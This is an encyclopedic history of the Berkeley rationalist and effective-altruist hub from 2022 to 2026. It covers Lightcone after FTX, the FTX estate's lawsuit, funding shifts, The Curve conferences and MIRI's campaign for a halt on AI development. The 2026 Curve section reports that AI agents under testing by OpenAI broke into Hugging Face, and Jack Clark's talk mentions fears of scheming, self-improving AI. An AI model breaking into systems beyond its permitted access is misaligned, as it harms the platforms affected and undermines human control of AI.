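# The Berkeley rationalist community after FTX and during the AI boom, 2022–2025

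## The Berkeley hub in 2022 and the collapse of FTX

The Berkeley hub is a cluster of nonprofits, offices and shared houses in and around Berkeley, California, where several hundred people work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them came through one of two movements, rationalism and effective altruism (EA). The rationalist community grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and the forum LessWrong, which he launched in 2009. Its members want to reason more clearly, and much of their writing is about predictable mistakes in human thinking. EA developed separately, largely in Oxford, among people who wanted to do the most good with their money and careers. By 2022 the two movements shared members, houses and funders.

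They also shared a fear that an AI system far more capable than people would pursue something its makers had not intended. The makers might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and humanity might not get a second try. Companies train modern AI systems on data instead of writing their rules by hand, so nobody can simply tell from reading the rules what a system will aim at. Researchers call the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend "alignment". Effective altruists found the case for this work compelling because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing as well as killing the present one, and very few people in the 2000s and 2010s worked on preventing it.

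Yudkowsky co-founded the oldest of the Berkeley groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. It spent most of its first two decades on the mathematical theory of alignment. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on reasoning. AI Impacts studied how AI might develop, FAR did technical alignment research, and the SERI MATS training programme brought newcomers to Berkeley for a few months of mentoring. Lightcone Infrastructure, led by Oliver Habryka, ran LessWrong and its sister site for research, the AI Alignment Forum.

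So much of this happened in one small city partly because of how the field passed on its knowledge. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal, Habryka (2024) recalls that in 2017 a newcomer could hardly learn alignment from published writing, because the field still depended on conversations with a few researchers. The forums eased that problem. Their users then told Lightcone that they most lacked collaborators and good feedback, and in 2021 Lightcone expanded into physical spaces.

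Three funders paid for most of Lightcone's work. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended grants funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. The newest was the FTX Future Fund.

### The Future Fund and November 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was an effective altruist who said he had gone into finance to give his earnings away. His foundation's Future Fund made grants for the long-term future of humanity, including AI safety. It opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million within the year, which changed what small nonprofits thought they could attempt.

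Lightcone received about $4 million from FTX in 2022, by Habryka's account. FTX also urged Lightcone to "expand aggressively", Habryka writes in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Lightcone was about to turn a Berkeley hotel into Lighthaven, a conference campus, and because of FTX's encouragement Habryka never planned for it to cover its own costs. He expected philanthropists to make up a shortfall of about $1 million a year.

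Lightcone completed its purchase of that hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, on 4 November 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Bankman-Fried and a few colleagues had been spending their customers' deposits, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which drew public attention to the hub's main subject. Habryka attributes a 2023 spike in LessWrong's traffic partly to ChatGPT, and blames FTX for a fall in activity on LessWrong and nearly every other site close to effective altruism.

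### The closing of the Lightcone Offices

The hub first lost a place to work. Lightcone had opened the Lightcone Offices in August 2021, in WeWork rooms in Berkeley, for people working on AI risk and related causes. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace 2023), Habryka estimates that 500 to 600 people used the rooms, counting guests and partygoers; he later recalled that more than 100 had roughly permanent access. Habryka and Pace report monthly costs of $70,000 for rent, about $35,000 for food and drink and about $5,000 for contractors, or about $110,000 in total. Lightcone's own staff time added some $75,000 a year. The rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, because Lightcone had wanted to start within weeks and to stay free to leave at short notice.

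In late January 2023 Ben Pace, who ran the offices with Habryka, told members on the office's internal chat that the offices would close on 24 March. Lightcone had meant to move everyone into the Rose Garden Inn, but Pace and Habryka wanted a clean break and time to reconsider their relationship to the whole network.

Habryka argued that the offices sped up existing people and projects, so they were worth paying for only if those projects were, on the whole, heading in the right direction. He had come to doubt that, and by January he thought further growth was likely enough to do harm that he could no longer justify the effort. FTX was his clearest example. He thought the fraud was unusual in scale but had fairly ordinary causes. His impression was that others in the network had the same loose attitude to honesty and the same willingness to push ahead with aggressive plans because the expected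 consequences looked good, though he said he was not confident about the details. In January he also worried about the AI company Anthropic, whose leaders he was not sure he could trust.

The bankruptcy cannot have been the whole cause, since Habryka had written down most of his complaints in October 2022, a month earlier. The October list was gloomier than the later announcement. He suspected that a large share of alignment research served mainly to make the field look respectable, and that talk of AI risk had drawn people into building AI faster. Several researchers had told him that they thought better away from Berkeley, though he did not know whether their output supported this. Influential people kept asking him to delete LessWrong posts on awkward subjects, including criticism of OpenAI's attitude to alignment, without first arguing against the posts.

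Some items on the list concerned Habryka's own conduct. More money and more shared offices had intensified the competition over who belonged to the inner circle, and even Habryka, who was as well connected as anyone in the hub, worried about being left out. He feared that founding the offices had entrenched a social ranking. He also admitted giving in to pressure to exclude interesting but socially awkward people, which he called "probably a terrible mistake".

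Pace's reasons were more practical at first. He thought that an office committed its owner to a fixed set of people and left little room to experiment, and that two sites would have split the team's attention. He had also hoped that members would take on ambitious projects together, but few had, and most new collaborations were between people who already knew each other well. He would have preferred something closer to a continuous festival of workshops and retreats, with a small office attached.

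Pace also thought the money was attracting more careerists, who wanted interesting, well-paid work among pleasant colleagues or had noticed how freely funders were handing out grants. One member told him it was often impossible to tell whether a newcomer was curious about a piece of research or working out how the rewards were distributed, because newcomers asked the same questions in either case. Another had come looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky" but, when Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities he had in mind, turned out to know little about him.

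Lightcone's own admissions decisions had helped to produce this. Pace explained that over the previous year he had based his choices mainly on people's good standing in effective altruism, and that major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX was one sign of it. A grant from Bankman-Fried's foundation worked as a kind of reference. When the foundation turned out to have been giving away stolen money, Lightcone lost a funder and one of the signals it had used to decide whom to trust.

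The messages are decent evidence of what the two men thought, because they date from the time of the decision and went to the people it would inconvenience, but they are weaker evidence about the hub itself. Before the announcement, Pace had interviewed the heads of the three organisations based in the offices and 13 other members, and he came away more hopeful about community-building because he learned of benefits he had not known about. Habryka himself raised the sharpest doubt. In the October list, he suspected that much of his unhappiness had a more common cause, which was that his social world was becoming more professional and he was losing things he had liked about it. He observed that people in that position tend to invent elaborate reasons why the old ways were better. He also felt threatened by the growing expectation that anyone in alignment should have advanced machine learning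 skills.

That suspicion does not refute the complaints, but it does explain why a fraudster's dishonesty so easily ends up in the same list as the arrival of people with better CVs. Pace's narrower charge, that money given quickly and on trust drew in people whose motives nobody could check, probably fits the evidence best. Lightcone did not give up on physical spaces. According to a later comment under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, the team regretted the network it had invested in but still believed in meeting in person.

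### The FTX estate's claim

Lightcone's dealings with FTX continued after the offices closed. When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining assets and legal claims form an estate, and new managers collect what they can for the creditors, who in FTX's case included the customers whose deposits had disappeared. The estate's lawyers wrote to charities across the effective altruist world asking for donations back, and collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing.

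Lightcone did not pay. Habryka said on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024 that it had spent or contractually committed nearly all the money by the time FTX fell, mostly on the offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. By early 2023, after paying for the hotel's renovation, Lightcone had run out of cash. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to give to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF's grant barely covered Lightcone's existing debts.

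He also left some of the estate's letters unanswered in 2023. Several bankruptcy lawyers had advised him to wait, saying that the estate might not yet be able to settle and would use whatever he told it against him. By 2024 he considered that advice "kind of a mistake". At some point Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000, apparently out of some $900,000 in assets and cash. He wrote that the estate rejected the offer without making a counter-offer.

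The estate sued on 13 May 2024, according to the docket on PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). CFAR is listed first among the defendants because Lightcone was legally a CFAR project. The other defendants include the company that held the hotel and Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., a corporation that Habryka had set up for future use. He said its most substantial activity had been receiving a $50 bank deposit. The two sides gave different accounts of the money.

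| | The FTX estate | Habryka, for Lightcone |
|---|---|---|
| Total at issue | About $5 million | About $4 million in grants |
| Two payments of $500,000 to a title company in July and August 2022, as a deposit on the hotel | A loan; FTX's records show no repayment | Never Lightcone's money; still with the title company, which had tried to return it |
| Use of the grants | In material part, to fund Lightcone and to buy and renovate the hotel | Mostly the offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum |

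The $1 million deposit explains the gap between the totals. Habryka's account is plausible, because the deposit was due to be returned the week FTX collapsed, when nobody there was answering. The dispute over the hotel is harder to settle. The estate's lawyers made their claim about the grants "upon information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for what they suspect but cannot yet prove, and they themselves traced the purchase price to a loan from a company that Tallinn owned. Yet FTX had approved $1.5 million in general support for Lightcone on 3 October, a month before the purchase went through, and that grant could have freed Lightcone's other money for the hotel.

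In July 2024 a Berkeley nonprofit asked the court to dismiss the estate's $5 million suit as "fatally flawed" (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*).

### Why a charity may have to repay money it has spent

A charity can owe money for a gift it accepted honestly and used as the donor wished, because bankruptcy law protects the donor's creditors. Section 548 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee cancel a transfer that a company made in the two years before its bankruptcy filing if the company acted with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. The trustee can also cancel a transfer made without such intent if the company was insolvent at the time and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in exchange. A donation brings the donor little that creditors could sell, so a trustee could cancel almost any large gift that an insolvent company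 made in that period. FTX made all its payments to Lightcone in 2022, well within the two years.

In 1998 Congress added an exception for charitable gifts of up to 15 per cent of the donor's gross annual income, and for larger ones that fit the donor's usual practice. But it covers only gifts from a "natural person", not a company, and it does not apply if the donor actually intended fraud. A recipient who acted in good faith may keep a payment only to the extent that it gave the bankrupt company something of value in return, and what Lightcone had provided went to its readers and office members. If the recipient has already spent the money, the trustee can recover its value instead.

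A court later applied this to FTX, whose estate had also sued Goodly Labs, a nonprofit working on AI, over $685,000 it received in 2022. Chief Judge Karen Owens of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware ruled on Goodly's request to dismiss the suit in February 2026, in *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*. Goodly argued that the money had come from FTX's foundation, which was not bankrupt. Owens found enough in the complaint to treat the foundation as an extension of the bankrupt companies, because the same insiders controlled both and the money passed through the foundation to Goodly on the same day. She also accepted a link between the gifts and the fraud, because donations improved Bankman-Fried's reputation, which helped to hide the theft and attract investors, and he was allegedly counting on growth to cover the shortfall.

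Owens dismissed one claim, for unjust enrichment, because the estate had alleged nothing to suggest that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything wrong. The lack of such allegations did not defeat the fraudulent-transfer claims, which remained. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the estate still had to prove them. Lightcone had settled well over a year earlier, without knowing how she would rule.

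On the forum, Habryka called this part of bankruptcy law "kind of broken" and suggested extending the 1998 exception to foundations and companies. A commenter who seemed to know the law disagreed, arguing that FTX had made all these payments within about seven months and that a generous exception would encourage the owner of any failing company to give its money to favoured causes before it collapsed. The commenter added that the exception would not cover frauds like FTX's, because it excludes transfers made with actual intent to defraud, and that the charity had got some good from the money while FTX's victims had got nothing. The last point seems to me the strongest on fairness, though it does little to explain how a nonprofit with no money left is supposed to pay.

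### The settlement

Lightcone and the estate settled before the end of 2024, for $1.7 million by Habryka's account in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. He describes this as around half of what FTX had given, though it is nearer 43 per cent of his own figure of about $4 million in grants. The settlement was about a third of what the estate had sued for and more than twice the offer it had turned down. Legal fees came to a further 15 per cent of the original funding, or roughly $600,000, and the defence took up most of Habryka's energy for a year.

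Habryka concedes that "returned" is a loose word, because the original money was long gone. Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation put up the $1.7 million as an advance on future donations. Tallinn would pay only half of whatever SFF's advisers recommended for Lightcone until the withheld halves added up to $1.29 million. Lightcone was thus repaying the grants that had paid for the offices in 2022 out of its budget for the years after 2024.

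## New funders, a conference venue and The Curve

In 2024, the year the FTX estate sued it, Lightcone also lost Open Philanthropy as a funder. Open Philanthropy's main backers, Moskovitz and Tuna, gave through a foundation called Good Ventures, which announced that it would stop funding some "sub-causes" that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving. It didn't publish a list, but forum users soon worked out that it would no longer fund research on the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates or on whether digital minds might matter morally. According to Habryka, it would also stop funding almost anything that involved building up the rationalist community.

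Good Ventures said it made the decision because its leaders had limited attention. It had taken on new causes quickly, and working across so many had "stretched us too thin". It added that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work. Moskovitz gave a longer explanation in comments under Open Philanthropy's notice on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that grants took energy and political influence and caused him stress, and that these limited him more than money did. In 2019 his foundation had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney, and many people in the city held Moskovitz responsible for Boudin, though he had not voted for him. He concluded that he would be blamed for whatever his money led to, however many intermediaries it passed through. He therefore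 cut funding where he had little conviction and expected the most trouble.

Habryka thought the reason was mainly reputation, and on the forum he called the new policy a blacklist. Moskovitz answered that "PR risk" was too narrow a term, but he conceded much of Habryka's point. He had first tried to judge doubtful grants one at a time and found that he could not predict which would go wrong. He no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the decisions to its staff, so he had made broad cuts. He also disliked what rationalists call decoupling, the habit of weighing an idea separately from the people and causes associated with it. He wrote that rationalists who wanted a free hand should find funders who shared that ideal.

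The two accounts are compatible. Good Ventures was short of attention, and rationalist projects used up more of it than Moskovitz thought they were worth, partly because of who they associated with. But the announcement did not reveal that a whole type of organisation had become ineligible. Habryka slightly overstates his case when he says that none of his old funders had come to think less of Lightcone's value for money. Lightcone's appeal for 2026 quotes Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone. Rose thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had done AI safety a lot of good, but he guessed that extra money achieved less at a website whose users write most of the content than at many other grantees. He also said that Open Philanthropy had not decided on further funding when Good Ventures pulled out, and that he did not know what it would have decided.

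### One sixth of the old funding

Habryka estimated that one sixth of the 2022 funding remained. He treated that year's three main funders, FTX, Open Philanthropy and SFF, as having each supplied a third. The FTX and Open Philanthropy funding was gone, and Tallinn was withholding half of SFF's recommended grants to recover his advance for the FTX settlement.

The estimate is very rough, as Habryka says, and it covers only those three funders. Two cryptocurrency founders, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, gave $1 million each in 2023, and smaller donors also gave. Even so, Lightcone's annual spending fell from about $8 million to about $3 million.

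Overall funding for AI safety was growing meanwhile. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million in 2025. That October, Good Ventures reopened some of the funding areas it had closed, including digital minds, but Lightcone still could not get a grant. Lightcone covered its 2025 deficit of $3.1 million with donations, mostly from individuals. Habryka warned that he expected to close the organisation and start selling Lighthaven if he could not raise $1.4 million for 2026.

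Moskovitz became involved with Habryka again as a funder in 2026, through Lightcone Commons rather than a grant to Lightcone. Lightcone Commons is a platform on which several donors decide together what to fund. Each donor ranks projects, or ranks expert evaluators whose choices they are willing to follow, and donors who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. For the first round, with recommendations due around 23 October 2026, Tallinn had provisionally budgeted about $10 million and Moskovitz about $5 million. With those budgets, if both wanted a project to have $90,000, Tallinn would pay $60,000 and Moskovitz $30,000. Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on another $10 million from other funders, and the provisional list of others came to about $14 million.

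The platform fits Moskovitz's 2024 request for more donors in the field and control over his own grants. Donors can't veto each other's choices and don't have to fund them. Lightcone takes a 3 per cent fee, with discounts for large donors, so it would earn up to $600,000 from a $20 million round. Habryka, who keeps the accounts, is also one of the evaluators. That role gives him a good deal of influence over where the money goes, although donors can ignore his recommendations.

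### Lighthaven and its accounts

Lightcone had meanwhile bought the Rose Garden Inn for $16.5 million, with a loan from a company that Tallinn owned. It spent about $6 million and roughly a year turning the inn into a conference venue called Lighthaven, and the staff who had built LessWrong managed the renovation. Habryka, who had once run effective altruism's main conference series, thought ordinary venues forced people to stand in hallways, where a conversation could grow to twenty people or more. He filled Lighthaven's roughly 30,000 square feet with nooks that hold no more than about eight people.

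The campus did much better than he had planned, according to the figures in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* and the following year's appeal.

| | 2024 | Forecast for 2025 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.8 million | $2.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Running costs | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Interest on the loan | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Shortfall | $0.8 million | none | $0.4 million |

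Revenue for 2025 was $600,000 above forecast, but running costs were $1 million above it, so Lighthaven did not break even. Without the interest, it would have made a surplus in both years. The 2025 column also makes the year look somewhat better than it was, because it leaves out the $1 million in deferred 2024 interest that Lightcone also had to cover from donations. SFF was one of the funders that helped pay it.

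Charging for the space changed who came. At its old offices, Lightcone gave away desks and lunches and picked the members itself. At Lighthaven, its customers are event organisers who bring their own guests, so Lightcone no longer has to decide who deserves a place, but it has given up much of its say over who speaks there. Lightcone ran only two of the 2025 events: LessOnline, a festival for bloggers that drew more than 600 people, and Inkhaven, for which 41 writers paid to spend November publishing a post every day. Outside organisations ran almost all the others.

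In June 2024, Jason Wilson and Ali Winston reported in the Guardian that events at Lighthaven had given a platform to people with links to scientific racism. Their article also covered the FTX estate's claim that FTX money had helped to buy the building. Their main example was Manifest, a festival about forecasting and prediction markets, whose speakers included Richard Hanania, a political writer who had published racist articles under a pseudonym years earlier and later disowned them. Austin Chen, one of the organisers, replied that they had invited Hanania for his experience with prediction markets and had not asked any of the speakers in question to talk about race and IQ. Habryka maintains that FTX never gave Lightcone any money directly for Lighthaven.

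Moskovitz wrote on the forum that he did not want to wake up again to find someone he loathed on a platform he had paid for, but he did not name anyone. When he also complained that rationalists made room for fringe opinions, a commenter wondered whether he meant Hanania and objected that Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one. The objection is partly fair, but Habryka has a stake in who gets invited to events at Lighthaven because he wants to pick out the best people who attend and build a permanent community from them. Landlords are not usually responsible for a client's guest list, but he does not describe Lighthaven as an ordinary rental business.

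### The Curve

The same openness to outside organisers brought in people the old offices would never have attracted. Rachel Weinberg founded The Curve, a weekend conference about the future of AI, and 220 people attended the first one at Lighthaven in 2024. It aimed to get people who feared AI talking to people who wanted it to arrive faster. The event partly inspired a new nonprofit, the Golden Gate Institute for AI, which ran the second edition in October 2025 with the charitable funding platform Manifund. The institute's announcement, *The Curve 2025* (2025), argues that no single field can steer AI towards a good outcome, and compares the experts to blind men each holding one part of an elephant. The organisers planned for 250 people, and about 350 came.

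The organisers chose every participant, seeking lab staff, officials, academics, investors and journalists who disagreed but could do so constructively. *Reflections on The Curve 2025* (2025), by an attendee who helped run the event, lists among the guests the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, spoke about schools. Some sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, under which listeners may repeat what they hear but not identify the speaker.

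Attendees' views on AI were far from general opinion. In one poll, they put pins on a board to show how large they thought AI's effects would be, on a scale where 8 stood for inventions such as electricity and the internet, 9 for fire and agriculture, and 10 for the rise of the human species. Of the dozens of pins, most were at or near 10 and a handful were around 9. Only one was as low as 8, and the person who set up the board later explained that it was a sample to show people how to take part. The result is weak evidence about AI itself, because the organisers had invited only people who expected it to transform the world. But it does show that attendees rarely argued about whether AI would matter.

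Much of the argument was about how quickly AI would advance and be adopted. In a three-hour session, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems soon take over AI research, met Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who calls AI a "normal technology". He means that companies and institutions will adopt it slowly, as they did earlier inventions, and that this will limit its effects. Eli Pariser, in *What I Saw Around The Curve*, reports that the two agreed on more than their reputations suggest. Both thought that within a year AI might handle coding tasks four times as large as it could then, and that the industry's revenue might reach $60–70 billion in 2026. They also agreed that a system could improve quickly in the laboratory long before it changed much outside.

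They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. Kapoor thought this was a long way off, if it ever happened. Most of their practical disagreements follow from this one. If AI research speeds itself up, the slow pace at which ordinary businesses adopt AI offers little protection, because the dangerous part could happen inside a few companies before anyone else adopts the new systems.

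Speakers at other sessions didn't address that disagreement. Those who discussed jobs, privacy and democracy often assumed that AI would stop improving near its current level. Josh Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, spoke in *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age* about how AI would test markets, institutions and people's sense of purpose. He acknowledged that he was mostly assuming researchers would have solved alignment. The assumption is reasonable for one talk, but it probably made the weekend more harmonious, since people planning for different futures have less to argue about.

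Anton Leicht writes in *A Coalition For The Future* that a "grand bargain" came up in many private conversations. People worried about safety would get federal rules for the most capable models, and people who wanted faster progress would get a federal law overriding the state rules they disliked. Leicht met few attendees who would have turned it down. But many attendees had fought each other the year before over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and each side suspected the other would cheat or hold out for more.

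### Jack Clark's closing talk

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the last talk. He compared the situation to that of a child who wakes at night and fears that dark shapes are monsters, then turns on the light and finds that they are. He said he was afraid of AI systems that scheme and improve themselves, and asked the audience to help keep the lights on.

The first questioner asked Clark why he was building the monsters if he was so afraid. According to Pariser, Clark answered that a company working at the frontier can see the dangers early and publish what it finds, and that politicians and the public would then recognize the dangers and impose rules on the whole industry. He admitted that this was becoming harder to reconcile with running a business, because evidence of harm might also expose Anthropic to lawsuits, and he raised the idea of legal protection for companies that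 report on themselves.

Pariser thought Clark was sincere and the plan was one of the wildest ideas he had ever heard. He compared it to founding Shell out of worry about the climate, to compete with Exxon while being open about the harm oil does. His main objection was that Anthropic would need something like $100 billion, and investors on that scale generally get what they want.

Clark's plan depends on Anthropic continuing to publish even when publication hurts it, and on governments acting on what they read. He conceded in his remark about lawsuits that the first condition was already hard to meet. Legal protection might help with that, but it would do nothing about the investors or about whether governments act.

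### Whether the talk travels

Attendees praised the conference in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*. Sam Hammond, an economist at a right-leaning think tank, writes that it helps people from Washington see what technologists in San Francisco see. Weingarten says she came away with dozens of ideas for protecting students, and Clark noticed that Bay Area safety researchers and the hard right had similar worries and might form a coalition. The organisers asked for these comments and published them in their own newsletter, so they are likely to be favourable. Still, they come from people with little else in common, and several describe learning something specific, which is better evidence than general enthusiasm.

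Leicht shared the enthusiasm but doubted that the mood would last outside the venue. He thought public debate was moving towards whatever played well in a 30-second clip, and that the attendees might return to their factions. Within weeks, a public call to prohibit superintelligence had confirmed many people's suspicions of the safety movement, and hostile posts about Anthropic had confirmed suspicions of the movement's opponents. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were already putting $100 million into a political fund to fight regulation. But the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote a conciliatory post asking for more discussions between people like Kokotajlo and Kapoor.

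None of these accounts names a law or a company policy that came out of the weekend. The organisers had kept out people who argue in bad faith and let speakers stay anonymous. Those conditions made the conversations good, but they do not exist in Congress or on social media. So Leicht's doubt seems justified, at least about the conference as a way of making policy. The conference probably had more effect through the acquaintances people made, though that effect would be slow and hard to trace.

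The mood at the third conference, in October 2026, was much darker. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one lab leader at the conference said this had substantially increased his fear of losing control. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, describes people who were friendly on the surface but felt a dread close to panic. A year earlier, he had found that people generally thought recursive self-improvement was perhaps a few years away, perhaps much longer. This time, most people he spoke to expected it to begin in earnest within three to six months unless something changed.

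Proposals to limit AI had also become respectable. Several speakers suggested capping how intelligent future systems may become, according to Newsroom America's *Calls to Cap How Smart AI Is Allowed to Get* (2026), which summarises a report in the newsletter Platformer. Such a cap could amount to a ban on superhuman AI, depending on how far the labs went. The speakers gave few details, and the Chatham House Rule kept their names out of the report.

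More than 1,300 employees and leaders of the top labs had signed a milder letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. The Curve may have helped people get used to such ideas, but the Hugging Face break-in more likely caused the new urgency, and news of it also reached people who had never heard of Lighthaven. A friend of Pariser's at a major lab listened to a rival's plan for keeping AI under control and told him, with some disappointment, that it was basically the same as their own. The friend said that every lab had a plan for the next 14 months but that nobody had a reasonable plan for what came after.

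## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turns from research to campaigning

Limits on AI sounded much stranger in March 2023, when Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that governments should stop the training of large AI systems everywhere. MIRI had little political experience, but it took up campaigning because its leaders had concluded that alignment research, including their own, would not be finished in time.

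MIRI had changed course before. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its founders' goal in 2000 was to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It later spent several years building up the rationalist community, then worked on the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason and decide.

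In 2017 MIRI started a more ambitious programme, hoping to find a practical alternative to gradient descent that would produce AI that was easier to align. Developers use gradient descent to make modern AI systems, adjusting a system's internal numbers little by little to improve its outputs. MIRI kept much of the work private for fear of helping others build dangerous systems. In December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI was also considering leaving the Bay Area.

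MIRI had no plan to replace the programme. Over the next two years it scaled back its research, held long discussions with other alignment researchers and wrote up its reasons for pessimism. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The announcement was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that it opened with the claim that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. MIRI's despair therefore predated both the fall of FTX and the release of ChatGPT.

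### The response to ChatGPT and the TIME article

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were better than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which made them more pessimistic, but the public's reaction was more encouraging than they had expected. Yudkowsky gave a bleak interview to the podcast Bankless in February 2023. His TIME article in March called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week, and a reporter raised it at a White House briefing, according to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter.

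More established figures soon gave related warnings in public, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That winter the US Senate invited Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, to a closed forum with fifteen other guests. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking them for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Bourgon's written statement (2023) still described MIRI as a research nonprofit that studied the technical side of making AI safe.

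MIRI's strategy update of January 2024 made the change official. The institute now put policy first, then communications in support of it, then research. Its goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us," Bourgon wrote, but every other plan MIRI's leaders knew of seemed even less likely to work.

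In May 2024 MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, wrote more bluntly in its *2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Several people had advised her to be diplomatic and ask for less. She answered that many organisations already did that, and that some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private. She thought politicians who only half understood the danger would bargain any law down into a useless compromise. In the meantime MIRI asked governments and labs to install an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and monitoring of computer chips they would need to stop dangerous projects later.

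Duleba also listed what MIRI would leave to others, including protests and frightening demonstrations of AI. She wanted MIRI to depend less on Yudkowsky, whose limited time and stamina were already holding it back. MIRI has followed these plans only loosely. Its biggest project of 2025 was a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, though Soares and Bourgon have since made many of the public appearances. In June 2026, MIRI's newsletter advertised a protest march in San Francisco.

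### Staff and money

MIRI kept its mathematical theory research group the same size through 2022. After 2023 it hired mainly for communications and a technical governance team, which works out how a government could monitor chips or verify a treaty. The governance team's first members were Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, and Peter Barnett. By December 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI by then described its remaining alignment research as "a small amount".

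The change did not make MIRI much larger. According to its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI spent between $5.4 million (in 2022) and $7.7 million (in 2020) a year from 2019 to 2024, and about $7.1 million in 2025. It had relied on gifts made in 2020 and 2021. At the end of 2024, it had $16 million in reserve but did not know how many of the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund campaigning.

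MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from SFF. Of roughly 350 donors, 155 had given before, and they supplied 62 per cent of the individual donations. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled after two gifts early in 2026. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had stopped paying for rationalist community-building, gave $10 million.

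### The argument for a halt

MIRI's case has four steps:

1. AI smarter than humans may come soon.
2. Alignment research will not be ready in time, and building such AI without it would probably kill everyone.
3. Campaigners can persuade governments to act.
4. An international halt, enforced by treaty, is therefore the best remaining plan.

MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023 on when human-level AI would arrive. Their median estimate was nine years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one researcher who said 52. In August 2025, *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprising if such AI were still two decades away. MIRI's critics on LessWrong mostly did not dispute this part of its argument. The timing doesn't have to be very precise, since a treaty that might take ten years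 to negotiate would be urgent even if such AI were twenty years away.

They argued much more about alignment. One commenter under the strategy update thought researchers might solve the technical problem within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The commenter counted only 10 to 20 people who had ever tried an original approach, many of whom shared the same assumptions, and argued that a field can look stuck until someone has the right concept. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether because they were all committed to the idea of absolute rest, until Einstein did without it.

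The history is selective, because nobody writes about the confused fields in which no Einstein turned up. But the objection does weaken the argument that the whole problem is hopeless because MIRI failed to solve it. It is less effective against the call for a halt. If the commenter's estimate of ten years and MIRI's of nine were both right, the solution and the danger would arrive at about the same time, which is a reason both to fund more research and to give it more time.

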